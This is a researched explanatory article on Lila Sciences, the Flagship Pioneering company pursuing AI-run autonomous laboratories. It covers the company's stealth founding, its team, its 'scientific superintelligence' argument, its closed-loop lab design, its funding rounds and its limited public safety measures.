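# Lila Sciences: its founding inside Flagship Pioneering and its public launch in March 2025

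## How Flagship Pioneering built Lila before announcing it

Lila Sciences, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to have artificial intelligence (AI) carry out every step of the scientific method in automated laboratories, a goal it calls "scientific superintelligence". Flagship Pioneering, a firm that creates biotechnology companies, built Lila out of public view and unveiled it on 10 March 2025. At that time, investors had committed $200 million in seed (first-round) funding but may not have paid all of it yet.

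Flagship's business is venture creation. It thinks up a company itself, staffs it with its own scientists and pays for the first experiments, whereas an ordinary venture capital firm buys a share in a company that founders bring to it. Outside investors usually arrive later. Flagship Pioneering's *Process*, an undated account of the method, describes the firm's people as "the principal founders, funders, and owners of our companies". The Pharma Letter's *Flagship Pioneering* likewise classes the firm as a founder and builder more than a financial sponsor, and notes that it often keeps its ownership and its influence over governance for the long term.

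In March 2025, Lila's chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, was also a general partner at Flagship. Lila's chairman, Noubar Afeyan, was Flagship's founder and chief executive. These roles are relevant when weighing early statements about Lila, because the people describing the company to the public also held senior positions at its investor.

### Flagship's stages, and Lila's passage through them

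A Flagship company begins as an "exploration", a question of the form "What if...?" Flagship's scientists vary the hypothesis, present it to outside experts and keep the versions that survive scrutiny. Promising explorations become prototype companies, or ProtoCos, which get serial numbers (FL1, FL2) instead of names. A founding team tests the science in the laboratory, and Flagship closes the ProtoCos whose science does not hold up. Each year the firm runs 80 to 100 explorations, starts eight to ten ProtoCos and forms six to eight companies at the next stage. If those rates are typical, most explorations never become ProtoCos.

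Margo Georgiadis, a CEO-partner at Flagship, explained the numbering in Stanford eCorner's *A Process for Innovation* (2024). She said Flagship withholds the name "'cause we don't wanna fall in love with it."

A ProtoCo that passes its tests becomes a NewCo and gets a name, a large capital commitment from Flagship, a board, a chief executive and a leadership team. Finally, Flagship spins the NewCo out as a GrowthCo, whose managers raise money from outside investors, sign partnerships and often take the company public.

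Flagship has published no stage-by-stage history of Lila, but part of it can be reconstructed from a trademark application and some old job advertisements. Trademarkdir's *LILA Trademark*, an online copy of the US trademark record, dates the application for "LILA" to 2 October 2024. It lists Lila Sciences, Inc. and Flagship Labs 97, Inc. as owners at the same address, and shows an ownership update on 1 April 2025, three weeks after the launch. Lila's serial number was most likely FL97, but this is an inference because no public document records the change of name.

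The advertisements support it. In one online by May 2024, Flagship Labs 97 said it was applying artificial intelligence "to transform all science". By September 2024 it was recruiting for an effort to transform "every aspect of the scientific method". Flagship Pioneering (2025) used the same phrase in its launch release six months later to describe what Lila would apply AI to.

If Flagship followed its own rule about names, FL97 had become a NewCo by October 2024 at the latest. It may have done so well before then, because a company operating in secret has good reason to keep hiring under its number after choosing a name.

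Flagship did not state which stage Lila had reached in March 2025, but eight outside investors had joined the seed round, and Flagship companies normally bring in outside investors at the GrowthCo stage. In effect, Flagship announced Lila and completed the company's first outside fundraising at the same time. The announcement came with $200 million in funding. By comparison, BioWorld reported in October 2025 that Expedition Medicines, a Flagship drug-discovery company, had left stealth after three years of incubation with a $50 million commitment from Flagship.

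### Flagship's record in early 2025

Flagship started in 2000. By Lila's launch, it said it had created more than 100 ventures and had over 40 companies in its portfolio. It put its assets under management at $14 billion as of July 2024. Georgiadis said 30% of its companies had gone public. The best known is Moderna, which made one of the main Covid-19 vaccines.

Flagship invests early, and other investors follow. In the FL97 advertisement from the first half of 2024, Flagship reported that it had deployed $3.1 billion of its own capital and that other institutions had later invested more than $19 billion, or about six dollars for each of Flagship's.

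Flagship's estimate of the aggregate value of its ventures has varied. The release announcing Lila's launch put it at more than $60 billion, the FL97 advertisement at more than $100 billion, and an advertisement for a neighbouring project, FL96, at more than $90 billion. Both advertisements are undated and may reuse older text, so the figures do not reliably show how the estimate changed over time.

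SiliconANGLE's *Lila Sciences raises $200M to accelerate autonomous scientific research* (2025) named three Flagship companies that were in trouble that month. Omega Therapeutics was going through a restructuring that would end in the original company's bankruptcy, and Ring Therapeutics and Sonata Therapeutics had both announced layoffs and the departure of their chief executives. The article also described Omega as a joint creation of Flagship and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which seems to be a mistake, because BioWorld describes Novo Nordisk as Omega's research partner.

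Omega illustrates the limits of the 30% figure. It had gone public, and Flagship was still printing its Nasdaq ticker in the FL97 advertisement. A listing means that investors were willing to buy shares at the time, but a company can go public and still fail. Flagship's record shows that it can start many companies and find others to fund them, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the science in any particular one will work.

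Lila also differed from other Flagship companies, most clearly in scope. Flagship's familiar names work in medicine or agriculture, whereas Lila was to work across the life, chemical and materials sciences. BioPharma Dive reported at the launch that Lila would not develop its own medicines but would help other Flagship start-ups and outside biotechnology companies with their research. The notes to a 2026 podcast with two Lila executives, Latent Space's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, call it "Not your typical Flagship company" and describe Flagship as a single-asset biotech incubator, meaning one whose companies each rest on a single product. Flagship would dispute that description, since it has long advertised its companies as platforms that each yield many products.

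### Two projects become one

That breadth came partly from a merger. A New York Times report from the month of the launch, *Lila Sciences Uses A I to Turbocharge Scientific Discovery* (2025), traced Lila to two early AI projects at Flagship, one on new materials and the other on biology. Molly Gibson, a computational biologist and co-founder of Lila, said the two groups joined forces because they were working on similar problems and trying to recruit the same people.

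Nangia (2025), in *Lila Sciences*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary's research arm, dates the merger to 2023 and attributes the decision to Flagship's leadership. In Gibson's slightly different account, the groups combined themselves. The difference may not matter much, because project leaders at Flagship are often partners in the firm.

The materials project was probably FL96. A job advertisement also online by May 2024 described FL96 as a separate company with a "novel AI and data-driven approach to materials discovery and development". The FL97 advertisement uses the same words to describe the "Physical Sciences effort" inside a company devoted to all of science. Flagship numbers its ProtoCos in order, so the two must have started close together. The simplest explanation is that FL97 absorbed FL96 and kept its description of the work. Job boards are slow to remove old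 listings, so FL96's advertisement could have stayed online afterwards. None of this is confirmed, and there is no comparable evidence about the biology project.

FL96's list of duties makes Gibson's explanation easy to believe. The person hired would train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on scientific papers and patents. They would also use AI agents built on those models to coordinate laboratory work, design tests and adjust the conditions for making a material. Apart from being limited to materials, this is already close to Lila's plan. A biology group doing the same with proteins or genes would have needed the same software and scarce engineers.

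Flagship still combines its own projects. Wu (2026) reported in *Flagship blends three biotech startups to form Etcelera* that in October 2026 Flagship merged Etiome, Cellarity and Empress Therapeutics into one AI-aided drug company, though those three had already launched under their own names.

### The founders

The number of Lila co-founders varies by source. Flagship's launch release named three, von Maltzahn, Afeyan and Gibson. Nangia lists seven, adding Alexandra Sneider, Scott Robertson, Ben Kompa and Jake Feala. MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025), a notice from MIT's materials science department, calls an eighth person, department professor Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, a co-founder, although the launch release described him as "joining the company" as chief scientific officer for materials.

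The lists of three and seven co-founders need not conflict. The release identifies as co-founders only the three people it quotes, and press releases normally give full titles to the people they quote. Flagship never presented the three as the complete list. Gómez-Bombarelli's status as a co-founder is more doubtful, because someone who joins a company at its launch is not usually a founder. He may have advised the materials project earlier, but there is no public evidence that he did.

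Von Maltzahn trained in biomedical engineering and medical physics at MIT and has spent much of his career starting companies at Flagship. Lila Sciences' *Geoffrey von Maltzahn, PhD* lists him as founding chief executive of four other companies, including the agriculture company Indigo Ag and the genetic medicine company Tessera Therapeutics. Only Nangia names Sneider, Kompa and Robertson as founders. Sneider is a chemical engineer and a principal at Flagship. Kompa finished a Harvard doctorate in machine learning and biotechnology in 2022 and then joined Flagship as an associate. Robertson, a former investment banker, was previously chief commercial officer of Solugen, which uses engineered enzymes to make chemicals.

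The strongest link among the people who built Lila is Generate:Biomedicines, a Flagship company founded in 2018 that uses machine learning and automated experiments to design protein medicines. Von Maltzahn was its first chief executive. Gibson co-founded it and, according to the Harvard Medical School page *Molly Gibson*, worked on its early platform, its data strategy and a group looking for new uses of the technology. Feala led its computational biology. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer at the launch, had co-founded Generate and been its head of machine learning.

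The core of Lila's team had already spent years at Generate, where software proposes a molecule, a laboratory makes and measures it, and the measurement improves the next proposal. Lila would extend that closed loop from proteins to science in general. The team's work at Generate is evidence that they could run such a loop in one field. Proteins are well suited to this approach, though, because a sequence of letters specifies each one and laboratories can make many variants in a standard way. A catalyst or a carbon-capture material may need different equipment at every step, which is presumably why the materials group mattered.

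### Was Lila founded in 2023?

According to Flagship's launch release, Lila was founded in 2023 "in Flagship's labs". Lila gives the same year on its website's "about" page, *Building Scientific Superintelligence to solve humankind's greatest challenges*, and BioPharma Dive and Nangia repeat it. The New York Times wrote that Lila had worked in secret for two years, which would also put its start in early 2023.

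The chief executive's own account implies an earlier start, around early 2022. In *Announcing Lila*, posted on the company's website on the day of the launch, von Maltzahn (2025) wrote of building "behind the scenes for about three years" within Flagship's labs. He repeated the figure in the post for the period in which Lila's team and platform had produced their results, so it was probably not a slip. *Scientific 'superintelligence' firm Lila launches with $200m*, by the trade outlet pharmaphorum, also mentions three years at Flagship, though the outlet may simply have taken the number from him.

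Flagship's stages may explain the different dates. The work could have begun in 2022 as explorations or as two separate ProtoCos, and the 2023 founding could refer to the merger or to the incorporation of the company that became Lila. This is an inference, because no incorporation record or founder interview that would settle the question has been found, and the trademark application is too late to help. Nangia traces the idea behind Lila to a 2022 interview in which Gibson said that AI should change what scientists do and not merely speed it up, but that opinion does not prove that a project existed.

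The starting year matters mainly for judging how fast Lila made its early progress, because the same results are more impressive after two years than after three. Von Maltzahn's longer figure makes that progress look slower, which is some reason to trust it.

### How secret was the stealth period?

Lila was in stealth until March 2025, meaning that it had not announced its existence, aims or results under its own name. A careful observer could still have worked out a good deal about it. From the spring of 2024, the FL97 advertisements described its central ambition and named the firm behind it. From October 2024, the public trademark application linked FL97 with the word "Lila" and covered a wide range of goods and services, from therapeutic proteins and drug development to batteries, semiconductors, paint, steel and concrete.

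Nangia reports that von Maltzahn also spoke at MIT in early 2024 about letting AI "access the real world" and closing the loop between computation and experiment. Nangia's is the only known account of the talk, and he doesn't say whether von Maltzahn mentioned a company.

Competitors could have read about Lila's plan a year before the launch, but Flagship withheld the results that might have shown whether it was working. The New York Times reported that outside scientists had been unable to evaluate Lila's work because of the secrecy. Some recruits evidently learned more. John Gregoire, a materials researcher, left the California Institute of Technology for Lila in 2024, partly because Lila's search for a new catalyst had succeeded.

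### The name

Neither Flagship nor Lila explained the name in the launch release, the launch post or the "about" page, and no founder's explanation has turned up elsewhere. The name may come from *lila*, a Sanskrit word for "play" that in Hindu thought can mean the free, creative play of the divine. That meaning would suit a company interested in open-ended discovery, but Lila is also an ordinary given name.

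## What Lila meant by "scientific superintelligence"

In *The scientific sprint*, von Maltzahn told IBM's Sascha Brodsky that scientific superintelligence, Lila's goal, is "the ability to conduct the scientific method at a level beyond human intelligence", and that this has to hold at every step.

By that definition, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist would not qualify, because prediction is only one step. Von Maltzahn did not say whether an AI would have to beat a typical scientist, the best person in a field or a whole research group. A research group would be much harder to beat. He also gave no test for whether an AI had met the definition.

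### How the closed loop works

At the launch, Lila listed the steps it wanted AI to take but explained little about how its system worked. Beam and Gómez-Bombarelli explained much more in their July 2026 interview with Latent Space, though the system they described was presumably more developed than the one Lila had in March 2025.

A person first gives the AI a goal, such as finding a catalyst that contains no platinum-group metals. The AI is a large language model that Lila has trained further to reason about scientific problems. It forms a hypothesis about what might work by combining what it has learned from the literature with the results of other software, such as programs that predict how a protein folds.

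The model then designs an experiment. This often means choosing what goes into each of the 96 small wells of a standard laboratory plate and which instruments the plate should go to. It sends these instructions to the lab as commands, as it would call a piece of software.

Some commands go to machines and others to people. Magnetic tracks carry plates between instruments and robot arms load them, while staff do jobs that are hard to automate, such as uncapping test tubes. Lila stores the instruments' measurements along with conditions such as the day's humidity, which may explain a strange reading.

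The model uses the results to propose the next experiment. Lila also uses them to retrain the model through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to good results and weakens those that led to bad ones. Some experiments take minutes and others weeks, so Lila has to wait for slow results and then coordinate the training.

Lila shows visitors a quick version of the loop. They pick a colour, and the AI tries to match it by making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose size determines the colour they emit. The machine makes one or more batches during a tour of 60 to 90 minutes and usually matches the colour. Few scientific problems have a single number as their target and results that can be checked this quickly.

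### How the goal differs from other uses of AI

In his launch post, von Maltzahn contrasted Lila's plan with AI that learns only from existing papers, gene sequences and chemical structures. Such a model can predict a protein's structure but cannot test the prediction in a laboratory. Lila wanted AI that could run such tests and, in a phrase that pharmaphorum quoted, be free "to experiment, to play, and to learn".

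Ordinary laboratory automation has the opposite limitation, in that the robots may work very fast but don't decide what to try next. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, described a process in which a scientist sets up the sequence of steps, the machines carry it out and the scientist analyses the results.

Lila also differed from companies that use AI to develop their own drugs because it left medicines to partners. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky that it would leave clean-energy products to partners too. The company still held to this approach in July 2026, when Beam ruled out running clinical trials.

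General superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Lila's goal covers only science, so its AI would not need to negotiate treaties or write novels well. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because an AI would need to read, plan, write software, weigh evidence and have original ideas to outperform people at every step in every science. Those abilities would probably be useful outside the laboratory too.

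### The argument for building it

Lila's leaders never set out a formal argument, but their statements at the launch fit together as four premises:

1. Existing text and data are not enough for the discoveries Lila wants.
2. AI can run every step of the scientific method.
3. Running far more experiments will bring out abilities that do not appear at a smaller scale.
4. Whoever runs the method at the largest scale, speed and intelligence will lead.

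If all four are true, it makes sense to build large AI-directed laboratories, and to do so before anyone else.

To support the claim about data, von Maltzahn said he believed "there is more in the universe than what is on the internet". That is true, but it does not show that a shortage of data is what holds science back. BioPharma Dive's launch coverage reported that certain biological data still have problems of both quality and quantity. The lack of quantity helps Lila's case, because its laboratories would produce more data. Quality is a harder problem, because running a misleading test thousands of times produces thousands of misleading results.

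The evidence that AI could run every step was a list of demonstration projects, whose data Lila had not published. In the same release, von Maltzahn said that Lila still "must solve the hard problems" involved, so the claim was a forecast.

David Baker, a biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, was doubtful. SiliconANGLE reported that he had questioned whether AI could ever make true breakthroughs without human intervention, and that he saw it as a tool for research led by people. His comments to The New York Times were milder. He wished Lila well and said its goal seemed "beyond anything I'm familiar with in scientific discovery," which expresses doubt but doesn't argue that the goal is impossible.

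Brodsky discussed Lila's plans alongside a more specific objection from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf was responding to other predictions about AI and science, not to Lila. He argued that breakthroughs come from people like Copernicus, who rejected what everyone around him believed, whereas AI trained on existing knowledge will tend to agree with it. Lila's approach partly answers this objection because its model can learn from experiments that contradict the literature, though somebody still has to think of an experiment worth running.

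George Church, Lila's chief scientist, told The New York Times that science suits AI because researchers can test whether an answer is true, which makes invented answers less of a problem. The ability to test answers is a good reason to expect AI to improve at answering scientific questions, but it has less to do with whether AI will improve at choosing which questions to ask.

Molly Gibson responded to worries about replacing researchers by telling BioPharma Dive that Lila was not "imagining a world in which humans aren't a part of the scientific process". This may reassure scientists about their jobs, but it also lends some support to Baker's view, because AI is still partly a tool if people remain necessary to the process.

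Afeyan proposed that scale will bring out new abilities, and he called this a hypothesis. He seems to have borrowed the idea from research on language models, some of which gained new abilities as they grew. No one at the launch presented evidence that the same happens with experiments, such as a comparison of Lila's AI before and after a large increase in laboratory data.

There are reasons to think it might not. In mathematics, a computer can often check a proposed answer almost instantly and very cheaply, so it can try huge numbers of them. Zitnik (2026) pointed out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question. Beam accepted the point about speed in the 2026 interview, saying that you can't make the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, go faster.

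Lila has responded by speeding up the measurements it can. Gómez-Bombarelli gave the example of porous materials that absorb carbon dioxide, which usually take about a day per sample to test. His team found a way to test 96 samples in about an hour, which he put at roughly 2,500 times faster. The new method measures a different property and infers the usual result from it, so the speedup is only as useful as the inference is accurate. It also shows that some of the delay in materials science comes from measurement methods rather than physical limits.

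The only support for the last premise, about who will lead, was von Maltzahn's own assertion. He told Brodsky that the winners would be those who ran the best real-world experiments at the greatest scale and speed, not simply those with the biggest AI models.

The A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows the risk of putting too much weight on speed. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026).

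Choosing experiments well can also reduce the need for scale. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes an AI system that found enzymes that were much more heat-resistant after searching less than 2% of the possible combinations. This is compatible with von Maltzahn's formula, which includes intelligence along with scale and speed, but it means that a smaller laboratory with better judgement could sometimes outperform a larger one.

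### "Fully autonomous labs", "with human guidance"

In the launch release, Flagship Pioneering described Lila as building "fully autonomous labs". Further down, it wrote that the platform would work "with human guidance" and that the AI would "assist scientists".

These statements are compatible if "guidance" meant choosing goals. Tobias and Wahab use a five-level scale of laboratory autonomy in which a person sets the broad research goals even at the top level, so Lila's laboratories could be fully autonomous and still have that guidance.

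At the time, however, people were still involved in nearly every round of experiments at Lila, so "fully autonomous" is best read as a plan. According to The New York Times, scientists typed in a request, refined it and then ran the experiments with the AI as a partner, repeating the process until they reached the target. Most of them were not specialists in the subject, which suggests that the AI supplied much of the expertise.

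### Was it the world's first?

Flagship opened the release by saying that Lila was building "the world's first scientific superintelligence platform" and fully autonomous labs, but the company description at the end called Lila the world's first already. The superintelligence claim is almost impossible to check, because Lila popularised the term and gave no test for it, though the claim about autonomous labs is easier to compare with history.

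Chemists had built simple closed loops by the 1980s. Tobias and Wahab describe a 1988 system in which a robot arm mixed chemicals, an instrument measured how much product formed, and software changed the quantities or the reaction time for the next run.

A closer precedent is Adam, a "Robot Scientist" that a team in Wales had running by the end of 2005. Its task was to find which yeast genes encode certain enzymes. Sparkes and colleagues reported that it generated 20 hypotheses, designed and ran experiments to test them, and confirmed 12. It got one wrong because its model of yeast left out a way cells regulate their chemistry. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, people only had to maintain the equipment and restock supplies while Adam was running.

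Lila did not invent the autonomous laboratory or the idea of automating the whole scientific method, and it was not the first to put a language model in charge of experiments. In 2023, Coscientist, a Carnegie Mellon University system that used OpenAI's GPT-4, was already planning chemistry experiments and writing the code to run them.

Lila's breadth set it apart from Adam, whose knowledge covered little beyond yeast metabolism. Tobias and Wahab found no laboratory at the top level of their scale as of July 2025, so Lila could still be the first to reach it.

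### What Lila said about safety

In the release, von Maltzahn described a mission to "responsibly achieve Scientific Superintelligence". In his post, he called it essential to pursue that mission "ethically, safely, and responsibly". Neither text contains a concrete safety measure, such as a list of forbidden experiments, a test for dangerous abilities or an outside review. The post lists 15 leaders, none with "safety" in their title.

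He was slightly more specific with Brodsky, saying that discoveries go through "rigorous validation" before anyone applies them in the real world. This would help catch a drug that doesn't work, but it does not address the danger, raised by IBM researcher Payel Das in the same article, that AI might come up with bioweapons or toxic materials, either by itself or because someone asked it to. The omission was significant because the company planned to connect AI to a working laboratory.

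In January 2026 Lila advertised for safety researchers in *Research Scientist I/II, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences* (2026). The safety team's first job would be to "build and implement a bespoke safety strategy", so Lila apparently did not have a complete one ten months after the launch. A profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a Lila scientist who designs tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and materials science.

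By July 2026, Gómez-Bombarelli could describe a specific precaution. Lila can hide from a model any instruments and materials that its task does not require, such as gas canisters when the model is designing antibodies. He worried more about accidents, such as mixing the wrong chemicals, than about malicious users, because only Lila's employees controlled the system. That reason for reassurance will weaken if Lila gives its partners more direct access.

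### How the argument changed in 2026

In January 2026, Beam (2026) made a much stronger claim about data in *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence*. Von Maltzahn had said that the internet did not contain everything, but Beam wrote that AI developers had largely used it up. He argued that science could supply an endless new source of tokens, the fragments of text and data that language models learn from. He also appealed to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that learn from large amounts of data and computing power tend to beat systems built around human expertise.

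At the launch, Lila mostly presented AI as a way to make discoveries. By July, Beam was telling Latent Space that the model itself was "the thing of value" and that the laboratory existed to generate data for it. Discoveries still mattered, partly because they showed that the model was improving.

Beam put Lila's collection at trillions of tokens in January and 10 trillion in July, and compared it with about 15 trillion for the entire internet. The comparison makes Lila's collection look more impressive than it is, because its tokens include long passages of reasoning that the model wrote and experiments then verified. A single measurement could account for a great many tokens, so the total is a poor guide to how many experiments Lila has run.

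He did offer some support for Afeyan's hypothesis, saying that Lila's general model often beats models trained for a single field when both have the same amount of data. If so, learning about one science helps with another. But he gave no figures, and the comparison is about the variety of data more than the number of experiments.

Lila's executives had become more modest about autonomy. Beam said they were "not automation maximalists" and would keep using people wherever that made more sense. Asked whether the AI was doing fully open-ended experiments, he said "not yet". Gómez-Bombarelli said people had been approving the AI's decisions until about three months before the interview, but had begun to step back because its stranger suggestions were turning out surprisingly well.

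Choosing which questions to ask remains the least settled part of the idea. Beam said that reinforcement learning makes a model good at answering questions but not especially creative, and that Kenneth Stanley's team at Lila was trying to get AI to ask interesting ones. Two other Lila researchers contributed to a September commentary in *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It treats superintelligence as still to come and ends by describing the human scientist as "the one who asks the right question."

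## The March 2025 launch: date, money and team

Flagship announced Lila in a press release on Monday 10 March 2025. That day, von Maltzahn published his post on Lila's website, and The New York Times ran an article based on interviews with the company's leaders. Other outlets, including SiliconANGLE, followed within hours and took several of their quotes from the Times.

The copy of Flagship Pioneering's press release on Lila's website has a posting date of 10 March, but it begins with a dateline of 6 March, the previous Thursday, and the words "today unveiled". The version that Flagship distributed to the press is datelined 10 March and is otherwise nearly identical, apart from an added press address at Lila. The website copy is probably an earlier draft whose date nobody corrected, so 10 March is the date to use.

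### The $200 million

Flagship wrote in the subheading that Lila had "raised $200M in seed financing", but in the text below it described the money as "$200 million in committed seed capital". Investors who commit capital agree to provide a certain sum but may pay it in instalments, and some agreements release later instalments only if the company meets its targets.

Flagship did not say how much Lila had received by March 2025 or whether the rest came with conditions. Lila later included the full $200 million in its total capital raised. Companies often count money that investors have committed but not yet paid, so the total does not show that Lila had received all of it.

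SiliconANGLE called the sum "staggering", and it was far larger than most seed rounds, which often pay for little more than a small team and a first product. *Fierce Biotech Fundraising Tracker '26* (Russo, 2026) listed biotech venture rounds of $50 million or more, at any stage. Lila's seed round was $200 million, four times that threshold. Biomatter, a Lithuanian company that designs enzymes with AI, is closer to Lila in subject. It raised $18 million in November 2026 in a Series A, the round that normally follows the seed (Dina, 2026, *Lithuania's Biomatter raises $18M for AI enzyme design and a US push*). Both comparisons date from well after Lila's launch, but the difference in dates can't explain such a large gap.

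The word "seed" somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A typical seed-stage company is new, but Lila had spent two or three years inside Flagship and already had a laboratory, its own AI models and a full set of executives. Another company at that point might have called the round a Series A, though it would have been large even for that.

Lila's plan was also expensive because the company had to train AI models and build automated laboratories at the same time. Most AI companies don't need a laboratory, and most biotechnology companies don't train large models.

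### Who invested

Nine investors took part:

- Flagship Pioneering itself
- five venture investors: General Catalyst, March Capital, Altitude Life Science Ventures, Modi Ventures and the ARK Venture Fund
- Blue Horizon Advisors, an investment firm
- the State of Michigan Retirement System, a public pension fund
- a wholly owned subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's money

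Pension and sovereign wealth funds more often invest in start-ups indirectly, through venture firms. Lila attracted these large institutions as investors very early, though they may already have known Flagship.

Neither Flagship nor Lila disclosed how much of the $200 million each investor had promised, so it is unclear whether the round mainly shows Flagship's confidence in its own project or a large commitment from the eight outside investors. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, wrote that Flagship led the round. The release lists Flagship first but does not name a lead investor.

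The companies also kept the valuation private, so outsiders could not work out how much of Lila the investors had bought.

### What the money was for

According to the release, the seed round would pay for the AI platform, autonomous laboratories, "infrastructure for rapid scaling" and building the first AI Science Factories, Lila's name for laboratories whose instruments its AI directs. Flagship did not say how much money would go to any of these.

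The New York Times reported that Lila trained its AI on research papers, documented experiments and data from its own growing laboratory. Spending on laboratory space would therefore allow more experiments and provide more training data for its models.

SiliconANGLE reported that Lila would expand its laboratory space at Flagship's facilities in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and open offices in London and San Francisco within two years of the March 2025 launch.

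Flagship also promised that Lila's platform would "be open to partners across the life and material sciences industries". The plan was for Lila and a partner to work on a problem together. Flagship did not name any partners in the release, or give prices, a starting date or a rule for who would own a discovery. Ownership matters to a drug or chemical company because a patent on the result may be worth far more than the cost of the research.

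### The team

Flagship's release introduced five leaders besides the co-founders it quoted. Von Maltzahn's post listed 15 people, including himself. Eight ran the company or its science, and the other seven handled operations, information systems, products, communications, culture and sales. Lila launched with both a chief business officer and a chief commercial officer, so it evidently meant to find paying partners soon.

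George Church, the chief scientist, was the best-known member of the team. Mindplex's *Lila Sciences wants to build super-smart AI for science* describes him as a Harvard geneticist known for pioneering work in genome sequencing (reading DNA) and DNA synthesis (writing it). These technologies let biologists make and measure thousands of variants at once, and AI needs experiments on that scale to learn from. His appointment gave Lila credibility in biology, but the launch materials do not specify how much time he would give the company.

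Andrew Beam was chief technology officer and head of AI research. He had worked on machine learning in medicine as a Harvard academic and on proteins at Generate:Biomedicines. His job at Lila was broader because the company wanted one system that could reason about many sciences.

Kenneth Stanley's appointment was the most unusual. The release listed him as a senior vice president, and von Maltzahn's post gave his full title, "SVP of Open-endedness". Open-endedness is the study of processes that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal, as evolution does. Stanley and the computer scientist Joel Lehman had developed novelty search, a method that rewards a program for doing something it has not done before rather than for getting closer to a target. In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to get through a maze. Programs rewarded for approaching the exit tended to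 get stuck in dead ends, while programs rewarded only for novelty found the way out much more often.

Science has dead ends of this kind too, so Stanley's work suggests a way for AI to find discoveries that nobody thought to ask for. Tech Brew (2025) described teaching AI to think in novel ways as one of Lila's ambitious goals. But laboratory experiments cost far more than exploring a simulated maze, so a laboratory cannot afford to try every new one. A person or a model still has to select the ones worth the money. The projects Lila described at its launch all had defined targets, so they offered little evidence about this part of the plan.

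Two of the executives on von Maltzahn's list led work on materials. Rafael Gómez-Bombarelli, the chief scientific officer for materials, uses machine learning and computer simulation to design them. John Gregoire, the senior vice president for materials sciences, had built his career at Caltech around fast experiments on materials for clean energy. Between them they covered both halves of the closed loop, design and testing. (Flagship left Gregoire out of the release, so he appears only in von Maltzahn's post and in the press.)

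Chris Fussell, the president of operations, is a former Navy SEAL officer, not a scientist. Flagship called him "an author and expert in cross-functional collaboration". He co-wrote *Team of Teams*, a management book about getting separate military units to share information and act together. Lila had a similar problem on a smaller scale, with biologists, chemists, engineers and AI researchers from two different projects.

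Flagship included robotics among the team's areas of expertise, but none of the 15 job titles on the list mentions it. The closest title belongs to Jake Feala, senior vice president for the autonomous platform, whose earlier work at Generate was in computational biology. Lila may well have had good roboticists below the top level, but the absence is curious for a company that was promising fully autonomous laboratories.

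### What happened to the money

In September 2025, six months after the launch, Lila raised another $235 million at a valuation of roughly $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). A further $115 million in October brought this second round, the Series A, to $350 million.

| Date | Round | Amount | Total raised | Reported valuation |
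|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Seed | $200 million, committed | $200 million | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | Series A, first part | $235 million | $435 million | About $1.23 billion |
| October 2025 | Series A, second part | $115 million | $550 million | More than $1.3 billion |
| June 2026 | Series B, in talks | About $2 billion | Not applicable | About $8.5 billion before the new money |

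The seed round made up 36% of the $550 million that Lila had raised by October 2025.

The rise in Lila's valuation that autumn may reflect only the added cash. Bloomberg did not specify whether its $1.23 billion figure included the $235 million raised in September. If it did, the additional $115 million would bring the valuation to about $1.35 billion, which fits the "more than $1.3 billion" that Lila's law firm, Goodwin (2025), gave after the October closing. In that case, the October investors would have paid about the same price per share as the September investors, and investors would have valued Lila at roughly $1 billion before the Series A.

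Most of the original investors stayed involved. In *Welcoming New Partners in Our Mission to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2025), von Maltzahn named the investment firms Braidwell and Collective Global as co-leaders of the September round and thanked a longer list of investors. That list includes eight of the nine seed investors. Blue Horizon Advisors is missing, but the list may not be complete, since he introduced it with "including".

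The October backers included Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures; the chipmaker Analog Devices; and IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. IQT's interest fits Gibson's remark in the launch release that Lila's approach could make American research and development more resilient. Lila Sciences' *Announcing Lila's $350M Series A and Incredible Partners on Our Mission* (2025) is dated 10 October and announces the closing "today", but von Maltzahn later gave the announcement date as 15 October.

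By the following summer, investors were discussing a valuation of $8.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that Lila was seeking about $2 billion, with NVentures and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, as the main investors. Even without the new money, Lila would be worth more than six times its October valuation.

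The round had apparently not closed by early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Bets Up to $100 Million on Lila Sciences' AI Labs*, relayed a Reuters report that Lila was still in talks to raise money at a much higher valuation. The $8.5 billion valuation is therefore still under negotiation, and $550 million remains the last confirmed total.

### Sites and partners since the launch

By September 2025 Lila had its first AI Science Factory, and von Maltzahn wrote that it had run hundreds of thousands of AI-driven experiments. The launch coverage had mentioned offices in London and San Francisco, but he now described hubs in those cities and in Boston that would house both staff and AI Science Factories.

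Lila's largest known project is in Cambridge, where Sacra reported in mid-2026 that a 200,000-square-foot AI Science Factory was under construction and planned to open in the third quarter of that year. The building gives Lila high fixed costs whether or not customers fill it, which Sacra named as one of the company's main risks.

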